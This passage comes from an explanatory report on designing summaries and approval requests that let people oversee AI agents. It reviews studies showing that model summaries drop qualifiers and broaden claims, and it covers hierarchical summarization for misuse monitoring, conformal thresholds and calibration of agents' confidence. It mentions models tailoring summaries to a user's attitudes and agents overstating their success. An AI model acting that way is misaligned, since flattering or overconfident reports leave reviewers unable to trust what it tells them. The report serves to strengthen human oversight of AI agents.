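The other remedy compares two summaries, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both written with the improved instructions. An agent looks for points on which they differ, then searches the source for the relevant passages and reads them, making at least four such checks. It picks the summary that overstates the source less, or the one with better coverage if they are about equal on that. It can't edit either summary, because in early trials its edits made decisions less faithful to the source.

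On one Lockheed Martin call, managers described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, as fluid and impossible to quantify yet. They also warned that the charges already taken on older programs didn't rule out further problems. One summary listed Golden Dome among "the main new upside" and left out the warning, while the other kept both the warning and the uncertainty about Golden Dome. The agent chose the second. In a later test, one of the investor models was neutral after reading either the transcript or the chosen summary, but bullish after reading the rejected one.

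| Method | Flips on filings | Flips on calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the full source | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ask for the most material facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarize the document in pieces | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Delete low-information words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Merge two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Ask for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audit two rival summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

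On filings, asking for qualifiers and running the audit both clearly beat the basic summary. On calls, asking for qualifiers had no statistically clear benefit, and the audit had a clear benefit with only one of the two investor models. The audit's lead over asking for qualifiers was not statistically significant on either type of document. Processing all 300 filings cost $6.69 for basic summaries, $8.06 with the request for qualifiers and $9.07 with the audit.

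It makes sense to change the instructions first, and to add an audit where a mistake would be serious. Even then, about one decision in five flipped. As a useful fallback, the commercial product in Lee and colleagues' case study keeps the original document whenever the audit can't resolve the difference.

### Claims that grow broader

Financial summaries lost the facts around a claim. Summaries of research often change the claim itself, by making it apply to more people or more situations than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their sources, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They tested ten models and looked for three changes:

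- A finding about a specific group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Their clearest example is a diabetes trial. The trial's conclusion was that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

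Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the originals. For full medical articles, the researchers also compared three of the models with experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Other human writers, such as press officers, may do worse because they have reasons to exaggerate that these experts don't.

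Instructing the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds that a summary would have a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions, when only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
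| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Nobody knows why this happened. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this. The average effect only just met their standard for statistical significance, and Claude showed the opposite effect. Still, designers shouldn't assume that telling a model to be accurate helps. Lee and colleagues got better results by listing what the summary should keep, although they used different models and measured a different outcome. Making the output less random also seems to help. At a temperature of 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

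These figures probably overstate how often a summary would mislead someone, because the study coded the form of a sentence and did not assess whether the broader claim was justified. For example, it counted a change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers to "is associated with" as an overgeneralization, though few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the change in tense.

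### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated their coding on models from 2026. The nearest evidence is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. Giving the models more specific prompts or asking them to correct themselves didn't remove the advantage.

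GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. A coherent summary that leaves things out is a problem for oversight, because reviewers notice fluency more easily than omissions.

Automatic summaries can still drop hedges or present a correlation as cause and effect. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study in which five models each summarized 100 articles, and some of the summaries made these errors. The study also tested 1,105 people, who were less likely to read a cause into an abstract if a label named the research method. An oversight summary could carry similar labels, such as "from a sample of 200" or "from the dashboard only".

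*Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania research group's page, adds that models can shift their summaries to suit the user's attitudes. If that also happens in oversight, a manager who has told the system she is keen to finish may get a more reassuring request than a colleague who hasn't.

Models may overgeneralize partly because they accept broad claims too readily. *Generics in science communication* (2026) asked people and models to rate scientific conclusions, including ones without qualifiers such as "some" or "most". The models gave higher ratings than both laypeople and experts. A model that doesn't treat "the drug works" as a bold claim may be less likely to avoid it, though the paper raises this only as a possibility.

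Checking summaries for contradictions won't catch many omissions. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports an automatic check of one-line summaries against abstracts, which found contradictions in at most 0.4% of cases for any model. "The drug works" doesn't contradict "the drug worked for 26 weeks in this group", so a summary can pass the check even if it omits every limit on the claim.

### Summarizing a summary

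In a multi-agent system, the text that reaches the reviewer may have been shortened several times. An agent condenses its own history when its context window fills up, then reports to the orchestrator, which condenses the reports again.

*ConCise* (2026), a paper on making multi-step document search cheaper, sets out the theory. Let *Z* be the details that an agent confirms in one round, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ the successive summaries, each written from the one before plus new material. If the agent never finds those details again, then

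*I*(*Z*; σ₁) ≥ *I*(*Z*; σ₂) ≥ *I*(*Z*; σ₃)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Each summary can keep or lose what the last one contained about *Z*, but it can't get anything back. If each rewrite had an independent 90% chance of keeping a particular qualifier, the qualifier would survive five rewrites only 59% of the time.

A summary could lose nothing under the inequality, so how much is lost in practice has to be measured, and the evidence is rather indirect. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through repeated rounds of generation, mostly translation, and found that distortions built up, though tighter prompts and lower temperatures reduced them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how repeated compression silently drops rare details, which it calls "summarization drift". That is worrying for oversight,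 since a failed login may appear only once in a trace of thousands of words.

Whether a summary adequately covers an event may also depend on when the event happened. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries reflect the beginning of a source slightly more closely than its middle or end. The differences were small on average, but many agents discover their problems late in a job. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents that repeatedly compressed their history responded less to recent events that should have changed what they did next. Lost facts may not be the whole explanation, because the agents could look up earlier observations again and, at moderate lengths, deleting the oldest history worked about as well as compressing it, but the experiments don't fully separate the possible causes. An agent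 that gives too little weight to a warning in its own notes may also underplay it when reporting to the orchestrator.

*ConCise* avoids repeated loss by adding a short conclusion after each round and never rewriting earlier ones. The notes get longer with every round, so this only postpones the problem in a very long job. The method also can't repair a bad first note. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that a mistake made when a model compresses its memory is permanent, and that the loss is irreversible if the archive contains only summaries. The system should therefore keep the original trace and, where possible, write the reviewer's summary from it.

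*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling them apart requires looking at many requests, which together are too long for a model to read at once.

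The system's model first reduces each interaction from up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred, covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions so that a person can check them. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harms that aren't on its list, and it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that way.

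Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% as accurate enough, and 98% as complete enough, to judge harm. These figures include summaries with minor deficiencies, and they come from the company that built the system.

The second stage was harder to measure because its reports make broader inferences. When reviewers agreed that a report pointed to misuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that has misread the pattern may also cite the interactions that seem to support its mistake. But this check covers only reports that already look suspicious. To learn what the reports miss, reviewers would also need to sample users whose reports look harmless.

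### Signs of a loss

Some losses leave signs in a summary's wording, and a designer can look for them by comparing a sample of summaries with their sources. The examples below are invented and build on the clinics' case. A sign is only a reason to check the source, because many short, unqualified sentences are fair. Methods that guarantee coverage of critical passages help only if someone has classified the qualifiers as critical.

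| Loss | In the source | In the summary | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | "The dashboard lists a full backup, but nobody has tried to restore it." | "A full backup is available." | The source sentence has a "but", "if" or "although", and only one half of it survives |
| Scope | "In a sample of 200 patients, 197 had made no visit in the past year." | "The patients are inactive." | A number, date or named group has gone, or the past tense has become the present |
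| Hedge | "The errors may come from the new software." | "The new software causes errors." | "May", "suggests" or "is associated with" has become "is", "shows" or "causes" |
| Comparison | "The job will delete 41,200 records, against 3,000 last year." | "The job will delete 41,200 records." | A figure stands alone, with no earlier value, target or total beside it |
| Exception | "No holds in the northern register; the southern register rejected the login." | "No legal holds found." | "All", "none" or "no" appears where the source lists a failure, an "except" or a part not checked |

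## Choosing what must be kept

Comparing summaries with their sources reveals losses after they have happened. To prevent these losses, a designer has to decide in advance how the system will choose what to keep. The system can follow fixed rules that put certain kinds of fact in every summary, select the sentences that best preserve the decision, or score every sentence and keep those above a statistically calibrated threshold.

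| Method | What the designer needs first | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A list of what matters in every case | Facts that nobody thought to list |
| Selection by effect | Many past cases with known outcomes | Facts that were rare or absent in those cases |
| Scored threshold | Documents in which someone has marked the important sentences | Important facts that the scoring model rates low |

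### Five items that always appear

Some facts are decisive so often that a fixed rule should prevent any model from dropping them. The list below is a proposal for approval requests. Most of it rests on reasoning about thresholds, and only the item on assumptions has direct experimental support.

| Always show | In the clinics' request |
|---|---|
| Irreversible effects | Deletion is permanent. |
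| Unmet requirements | Policy requires seven years without treatment, but 3 of 200 sampled patients saw a doctor in the past year. |
| Assumptions that alter the result | The count treats "no online booking" as "no treatment". |
| Evidence gaps | Nobody has searched the southern legal-hold register. |
| Objections resting on evidence no one else saw | The backup agent recommends waiting because the storage log lists an empty file. |

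A reviewer should accept less risk when an action's effects are irreversible. Suppose a needless hold does 10 units of harm. If someone can undo most of the damage from a harmful approval, leaving 20 units, the reviewer should hold the action when the chance of harm exceeds 10/30, or 33%. If the damage is permanent and amounts to 1,000 units, that threshold falls to about 1%. She can reasonably ignore a 5% chance of harm when the action is reversible, but not when it is permanent. An action only counts as reversible if someone has tested undoing it, which nobody at the clinics had done.

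Summaries can easily omit unmet requirements because an account of an agent's work naturally covers the steps it completed, and readers tend to assume that finished work meets the request. A single unmet legal requirement can also determine the decision, whatever the probabilities.

Lee and colleagues found that restoring lost qualifiers undid more decision flips than restoring other facts, which is evidence for keeping assumptions in the summary. But any analysis rests on dozens of assumptions, so the summary should include only those that would change the recommendation. An agent can find them by replacing each assumption with its most plausible alternative and checking whether the recommendation changes. At the clinics, counting telephone bookings as well as online ones would have changed it.

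Evidence gaps need a rule because a method that selects from the trace can't select something that isn't there. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) makes this point about systems that search documents for evidence on a claim. If the search misses every supporting passage, no later calibration can recover one. In the paper's small trial of a complete system, the search found no evidence for or against 142 claims. The system could have declined to give a verdict on these, but it never did. The trial was unusually harsh, since most of the claims were a model's own remarks about missing context. For oversight, a simple program can compare the checks a job required with those that finished, and list the ones that didn't finish.

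A summary should include an objection and its evidence when the objector has read something relevant that the other agents haven't. If two agents approve a deletion without reading the storage log, and a third objects because of what the log contains, the two approvals are no evidence against the log's contents. The summary therefore shouldn't treat the objection as just one vote, as it usually would. If the objector read the same material as everyone else and only judged it differently, the summary can leave the objection out when other facts matter more.

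Ordinary software should fill in as many of these items as possible. For example, a deletion tool can have a fixed label saying that its effects are permanent, and a log already records a rejected login. Finding assumptions and matching objections to evidence will usually require a model, so people should check a sample of those entries against the trace.

### Keeping the list short

Lists of what must be kept tend to grow, because people add items after each incident and have little reason to remove any. The simplest defense is a fixed limit, such as five items and 60 words, so that anyone who adds an item has to remove or shorten another. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested limits on how much of a user's attention agents could take up with questions. Agents with these limits took up less of users' attention and got better overall results than agents that could ask freely. The users were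 simulated, and questions differ from warnings, so this doesn't show that a limit on warnings would work.

Anyone who proposes a new item should also have to name a decision it could change and a realistic value that would change that decision. The number of steps an agent took would rarely pass this test. Whether an action sends data outside the company would pass, but it doesn't need its own item because the list already covers irreversible effects, and nobody can recall data once it has left.

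The summary should include items only when they apply. If all the checks ran and found nothing, one short line can report that, but the summary should list any check that didn't run as an evidence gap. If it left the space blank in both cases, the reader couldn't tell whether a check had found nothing or hadn't run, which is the same ambiguity as in "no legal holds found".

An organization can decide what to remove by counting how often each item appears and how often reviewers act on it. An item that appears on every request and never changes a decision can move into the drill-down, the path from a statement to the evidence behind it. Rarity alone is a bad reason to remove an item. A legal hold may apply to only one deletion in a thousand, but it takes up no space in the other 999 summaries.

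When a request has more entries than fit, the summary can show those with the most serious consequences and give the number omitted. But a request that needs twelve warnings is probably too big for one approval, and it may be better to split the job or hold it by default.

### Selecting by effect on the decision

Fixed rules can't account for facts that matter only in particular cases. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, proposed choosing sentences that lead a model to the same decision as the full text. Ordinary summarizers determine relevance from the text alone, so a summary meant for assessing a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer may include a knee injury. A topic search would find sentences that mention the pancreas but could miss the patient's smoking history, which a model trained on outcomes may learn to use.

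Their method, DecSum, works as follows:

1. Train a model on full texts with known outcomes, so that it can predict the outcome of a new case. This model stands in for the decision-maker.
2. Run the model on the full text and on each sentence separately.
3. Try adding each sentence to the summary, and calculate a penalty for each result.
4. Keep the addition with the lowest penalty, and repeat until the summary is full. (The program actually carries forward the four best partial summaries, so one poor early choice does less damage.)

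If *X* is the full text, *S* the summary and *f* the model's prediction, the penalty is

*a* log |*f*(*S*) − *f*(*X*)| + *b* log *W*(*S*, *X*) + *c* *D*(*S*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights, all set to 1 in the main version. The first term measures faithfulness, meaning how close the prediction from the summary is to the prediction from the full text. *W* measures representativeness. It compares the model's predictions from the summary's individual sentences with its predictions from all the sentences in the text, and calculates how far one set would have to move to match the other. *D* measures repetition, and rises when sentences in the summary resemble each other.

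Faithfulness alone could allow a misleading summary. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers loved it, half hated it, and the model predicts 3 stars. A summary of three lukewarm sentences might also lead to 3 stars, but it would hide the split. *W* penalizes that summary because its sentences all lead to similar predictions, while the sentences in the full text lead to very different ones.

Hsu and Tan used data on 18,112 restaurants from the review site Yelp. A model predicted each restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from a summary of the first ten, limited to about 50 words or parts of words. Predictions from DecSum's summaries were very close to those from all ten reviews, with a mean squared difference of 0.0005. The difference was 0.339 and 0.368 for two ordinary summarizers, about the same as for randomly chosen sentences (0.356). It was larger still, at 0.436 and 0.539, for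 two explanation methods, which pick the sentences that seem to have influenced the model most. Highlighting influential sentences is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the model would predict from them.

The researchers then asked people to read summaries of two restaurants in the same city that had the same average rating in their first ten reviews, and to guess which would have the higher average after 50. Those later averages always differed by at least one star. Three people judged each of the 200 pairs with each kind of summary.

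| Summary | People correct | Model correct, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DecSum | 54.7% | 85.5% |
| Random sentences | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary summarizer (PreSumm) | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| Most influential sentences (integrated gradients) | 48.8% | 59.0% |

DecSum was the only method with which people did significantly better than chance (p = 0.017). It could have helped with one pair, for example, by including a negative sentence that pointed to the lower future rating of a branch of the pancake chain IHOP. PreSumm picked only positive sentences for that branch. But the human result is weak, because DecSum led random sentences by four points on about 600 guesses per method, and a rough calculation suggests that could be luck. The model also made far better use of the same summaries than people did, so a summary can preserve the information a decision needs without making it usable to people.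 Nobody in the main test read the full reviews, because people in a pilot had found them overwhelming, so it is unknown whether the summaries helped or hurt compared with reading everything.

For oversight, the main weakness of DecSum is that it preserves the model's decision even when that decision is wrong. If no past deletion involved an unsearched register, the model has no basis for treating one as important, and DecSum can drop it without penalty. DecSum was also slow, taking three days to process 3,623 restaurants, or just over a minute each.

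### After DecSum

Later work has trained summarizers directly on how well another model can make predictions from their summaries. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model summarizes a history of responses and is rewarded when a second model can predict other responses from the summary. *RASPER* (2026) similarly summarizes the medical notes from each of a patient's visits, and another model predicts the patient's outcome from the combined summary and other health records. The reward depends on how that prediction compares with the best earlier ones for the same patient. All of a patient's visit summaries get the same reward, so it doesn't show which one helped.

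These methods optimize for a model that reads the summary, and people may need something different. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) judged market reports by the trades readers made after reading them. Three experienced investors and three language models read reports by journalists and by GPT-4o. With the end-of-day reports, all three models were most accurate after reading the journalists' versions, and all three people were most accurate after reading GPT-4o's. Three people are far too few to establish a general difference, but the result is a reason to test summaries on human reviewers as well as on a model. Neither the people nor the models consistently beat random choice when they had only a summary.

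### A threshold with a guarantee

DecSum gives no assurance about how often it will drop something important. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, set out to provide one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off from past cases so that it will hold at a known rate in new ones. Their procedure, conformal importance summarization, has five steps:

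1. Someone marks the important sentences in *n* calibration documents.
2. A model gives every sentence in those documents an importance score between 0 and 1.
3. For each document, find the highest threshold that would still keep all its important sentences. This is simply the score of its lowest-scoring important sentence.
4. Sort these *n* values from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋. Here α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
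5. In a new document, keep every sentence that scores at least that much.

Suppose a designer has nine labelled traces and accepts a failure rate of 20%. The values from step 3 are 0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.81. The rank is ⌊0.2 × 10⌋ = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest value, 0.31.

A tenth trace arrives from the same source, and nobody has marked its important sentences. Since nothing sets this trace apart from the other nine, the score of its lowest-scoring important sentence is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. If it takes one of the lowest two places, it is below 0.31 and the summary omits an important sentence. The summary keeps every important sentence in the other eight cases, so the chance of keeping them all, called the coverage, is 8/10.

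In general, if no two values are equal,

coverage = 1 − ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋ / (*n* + 1)

Rounding down can only raise the coverage, and by less than one place in the order, so

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

For nine traces and α = 0.2, these bounds are 80% and 90%. Coverage is exactly 80% because 0.2 × 10 is a whole number. With α = 0.25, the rank would still be 2, so coverage would still be 80%, slightly above the 75% requested.

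The formula also shows how many labelled traces a strict guarantee needs. Nine can't guarantee a failure rate below 10%, because the rank would round down to zero. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand takes at least 999. At the clinics, even a one-in-a-thousand risk was enough to justify waiting.

A second setting, β, is the share of important sentences that a summary must keep to count as a success. Suppose a trace has five important sentences, which the scoring model scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Keeping all five (β = 1) requires a threshold of 0.1, which might let in most of the trace. With β = 0.8, the summary can drop one of them, so the threshold rises to 0.5. This makes the summary much shorter, but it loses the important sentence that the model wrongly scored at 0.1, which could be the failed login. A designer who wants to keep every fact that could settle a decision on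 its own should therefore leave β at 1.

### How much text remains

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, customer-service conversations, news, scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients. Average coverage closely matched the theory. On earnings calls with a target of 80%, coverage averaged 80% with 100 calibration documents and 81% with 25. But it varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for 100 documents and 8 for 25, so a team that calibrates once on 25 documents could easily end up with true coverage of 73%.

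The summaries were long. The researchers required the method to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in 80% of documents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scoring model that did best on earnings calls, the method removed 37% of the sentences from earnings calls, 49% from customer-service conversations and 14% from doctors' conversations. The average earnings call went from about 46 sentences to 29, though only about 10% of sentences in the calls were important. Lee and colleagues' bullet points were about 4% of the length of the original.

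A worse scoring model makes the summaries longer, but the guarantee still holds. Llama3-8B removed only 13% of the sentences from earnings calls at the same settings. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) reports somewhat stronger compression from a related filter, which met its coverage target and cut the text passed to a language model by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a 9,000-word trace would still be at least 3,000 words long. The method is useful for shortening a trace before another step, but it can't produce a two-line approval request.

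Asking a model to keep a given share of the important information is shorter but less reliable. When Kuwahara and colleagues tried this on earnings calls, only 55–70% of the summaries kept the requested share, against a target of 80%.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 80% is an average over documents like those in the calibration set. Jenkins and Cardei applied a similar method to evidence for and against factual claims, and coverage on the FEVER benchmark fell as much as 12.7 points short of its target. When they used FEVER's threshold for supporting evidence on a different benchmark, coverage was 78% instead of 90%. An organization that changes its agents or gives them a new kind of job should therefore label new traces and calibrate again.

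An average can also hide complete failure on the cases that matter most. Suppose 2% of traces contain a failed safety check and the threshold drops it every time. The method can still reach 90% coverage overall by succeeding on 92% of the other traces. This is a realistic danger with the scoring instructions that Kuwahara and colleagues used, which rate a sentence by how well it fits the document's overall message. A sentence about a failed login fits poorly when the rest of the job succeeded. The designer can instead rate sentences by whether they might change the choice between approving and waiting. The guarantee holds whichever criterion she uses, provided she settles on it before calibrating.

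Calibrating separately for different kinds of document can help. When Jenkins and Cardei did this for groups of FEVER claims, coverage of supporting evidence rose from 91.4% to 94.6%, though they chose this method after seeing that coverage had missed its 95% target. They required at least 30 labelled examples per group, and few organizations will have 30 traces with the same rare failure.

Coverage also depends on who marked the important sentences. In an example from Kuwahara and colleagues, a doctor and a hospital administrator would mark different parts of the same notes and so get different thresholds. If a model does the marking, the guarantee covers what that model marked as important. Research that Lee and colleagues cite found only a weak match between models' and people's judgments of importance.

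Labels can also be one-sided. When Jenkins and Cardei calibrated only for evidence supporting a claim, their system returned none of the evidence against it. With a separate threshold for each side and a target of 90%, it returned at least one valid supporting passage for 92% of the claims that had supporting evidence, and at least one valid opposing passage for 93% of those that had opposing evidence. For claims with evidence on both sides, it returned valid passages from both 84% of the time. A designer can do the same by separately labelling reasons to approve and reasons to hold.

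The guarantee applies only to sentences that the system copies word for word. Kuwahara and colleagues also passed the selected sentences to a model and told it to shorten and smooth the text while keeping all the information. Coverage was lower than for the copied sentences, but well above that of summaries of about the same length written directly from the source. Summaries should therefore quote critical sentences directly, and the model can write the text around them.

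### Dividing the space

A designer can use all three methods on one request. For the clinics, she might set aside 60 words for the always-show list and have software fill in as much of the list as possible. If the trace is too long for a model to read reliably, a calibrated threshold with β = 1 can shorten it next. Selection by effect can then fill the remaining space. This order matters because the always-show items should come from the original trace and the system's own records, so that a low importance score can't remove them.

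Most organizations will have to start with the rules alone, since they have neither outcomes from past cases nor labelled traces. They can collect outcomes by having the system save each trace with the reviewer's decision and what happened afterwards. They can also have someone mark the important sentences in two traces a week, which would produce about 100 labelled traces in a year, as many as Kuwahara and colleagues used.

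## Deciding which uncertainty to show and how

What a reviewer should do depends on what the agent is unsure about. Many agents can add a short line such as "Confidence: 80%" to a request, but it leaves that information out.

### Facts, consequences and plans

Suppose the clinics' request had ended with "80% confident". The agent could have meant any of these:

- It is unsure of a fact, such as how many of the patients are still active. Someone can look up more records.
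- It is unsure what the action will do. Deleting a record might break an unpaid invoice that refers to it. Reading more patient records won't settle that, but someone can delete ten records in a copy of the database and see what happens.
- It is unsure whether its plan is sound. Online bookings may be a poor guide to who is inactive, or the person who asked for "old records" to go may have meant something else. A colleague can review the method, and the person who set the task can say what she meant.

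Combining the three doubts into one figure can hide the serious one. If an agent's confidence is 99% in its facts, 99% in the consequences it predicts and 60% in its understanding of the request, its average confidence is 86%.

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole job succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-step job in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. But the job succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

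Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into chance, which nobody can reduce, and ignorance, which more information can reduce. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that this division doesn't suit such agents, partly because the task itself may be unclear at the start. If a user hasn't said what she wants, the agent can reduce that doubt by asking her, but not by thinking harder. For a summary, sorting doubts by what would settle them is more useful. Lin and colleagues' survey similarly pairs an ambiguous instruction with a question to the user, missing knowledge with a search, an unreliable tool with a repeated query or a second source, and an early mistake with going back and replanning.

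Splitting a single confidence figure in two can change what an agent does. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might have low confidence because hundreds of shirts match or because the user didn't give a size, and only the second problem is a reason to ask the user a question.

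Matsnev tested five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, half of which deliberately left out a detail. The score combined how many of the agent's questions were necessary with how many of the unclear tasks it asked about. On the household tasks, the average score was 73% higher with two numbers than with a single confidence figure. Some of this gain may come from a rule that made the agent ask whenever the second number passed a set level.

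### When the spread of an estimate matters

Even doubt about a single fact can take two forms that require different requests. With the earlier losses of 100 for approving a harmful action and 10 for holding a harmless one, holding is better when the risk of harm is above 9.1%.

An agent proposes updating the software on two servers. On the first, such updates cause damage 6% of the time, and nothing the reviewer could look up would help predict which ones will. On the second, the risk is 1% if the server runs the new operating system and 11% if it runs the old one. The agent hasn't checked which it runs, and both are equally likely, so the overall risk is also 6%.

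If the reviewer has to decide now, she should approve both updates, at an expected loss of 6 each. But if she can find out which system the second server runs, she can do better:

| Operating system | Risk | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1% | Approve | 1 |
| Old | 11% | Hold | 8.9 |

Her average loss is then 4.95, so the check is worth up to 1.05. A request that includes only "6% risk" gives her no reason to run the check.

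The check has to be reliable. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, its value falls to 0.5. At 80% it is worth nothing, because the risk is only 9.0% even when the check indicates the old system, so she should still approve.

Even a wide spread doesn't matter if the reviewer should make the same choice at both ends, as with the number of active patients at the clinics. The request should show the spread whenever its two ends call for different choices and the reviewer could check or wait. Showing it can also help a reviewer who has to decide at once, because she may already know which system the server runs.

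Uncertainty is also worth showing when an action affects a batch. Suppose the agent wants to update 100 servers that all run the same system, but nobody knows which system it is. The expected number of failures is six, but the actual number will probably be about one or about eleven, depending on the system. That matters if the reviewer's team can repair six servers in a day but not eleven.

Printing "1–11%" would be better than "6%", but it leaves out what the two ends depend on. A more useful line is "Risk is 1% on the new operating system and 11% on the old. Nobody has checked which one this server runs." The first server's 6% can be investigated too. If a trial run could reveal for certain whether an update would do damage, it would be worth up to 6 on either machine.

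### Where the figures come from

All this assumes that the 6% figure is accurate. An organization with good records can calculate it from past outcomes, but often the figure is just a model's output when prompted for an estimate. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a design in which the system acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. In that design, nobody reviews a wrong answer that scores above the threshold.

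A model's stated confidence matches its results better on some tasks than on others. Lin and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which large models, given suitable prompts, were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration is much worse on longer jobs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

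| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

Overconfidence on its own would be fairly easy to fix. Rescaling GPT's estimates to fit its record shrank the average gap between estimates and results from 42 percentage points to 1. The harder problem is that the estimates barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT had estimated 35%, its overall success rate, for every task, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't have helped anyone decide which solutions to check. Designers therefore need to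 test whether estimates separate successes from failures as well as whether they match the overall success rate.

Seeing the finished work may have made the estimates worse. With all three models, agents that estimated the chance of success beforehand, from the task and the existing code, separated successes from failures slightly better than agents that reviewed the finished work, though the differences weren't statistically significant. In one case, the first agent estimated 45% because it didn't know an exact setting that the solution needed. The reviewing agent saw a plausible solution that turned out to fail, and estimated 82%.

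Telling the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so rescaling the estimates would have reduced overconfidence more cheaply. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, but the difference was again not significant.

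The bugs themselves may be more useful than the number. One solution was supposed to make a library catalog return a new identifier. The ordinary check gave it 85%, but the bug-hunting agent gave it 25% and explained that a later step would drop the identifier from the output. A reviewer can't do much with the 25% alone, but she can confirm the explanation by looking at the code.

The errors in an agent's stated confidence also change as a job gets longer. Lin and colleagues followed four models over as many as 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the job, which is when someone accepting finished work would read the confidence figure.

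Signals from inside a model may indicate its uncertainty better than the text it produces. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted three small models' success more accurately from their internal activity than from their text. But Matsnev points out that most commercial services don't give customers access to that activity.

A percentage should come with its source. "Damage in 20 of 340 past updates" and "agent's own estimate: 6%" give about the same rate, but they warrant different levels of trust. If nobody has compared the agent's estimates with outcomes, it is probably better to leave the number out and list the specific reasons for doubt.

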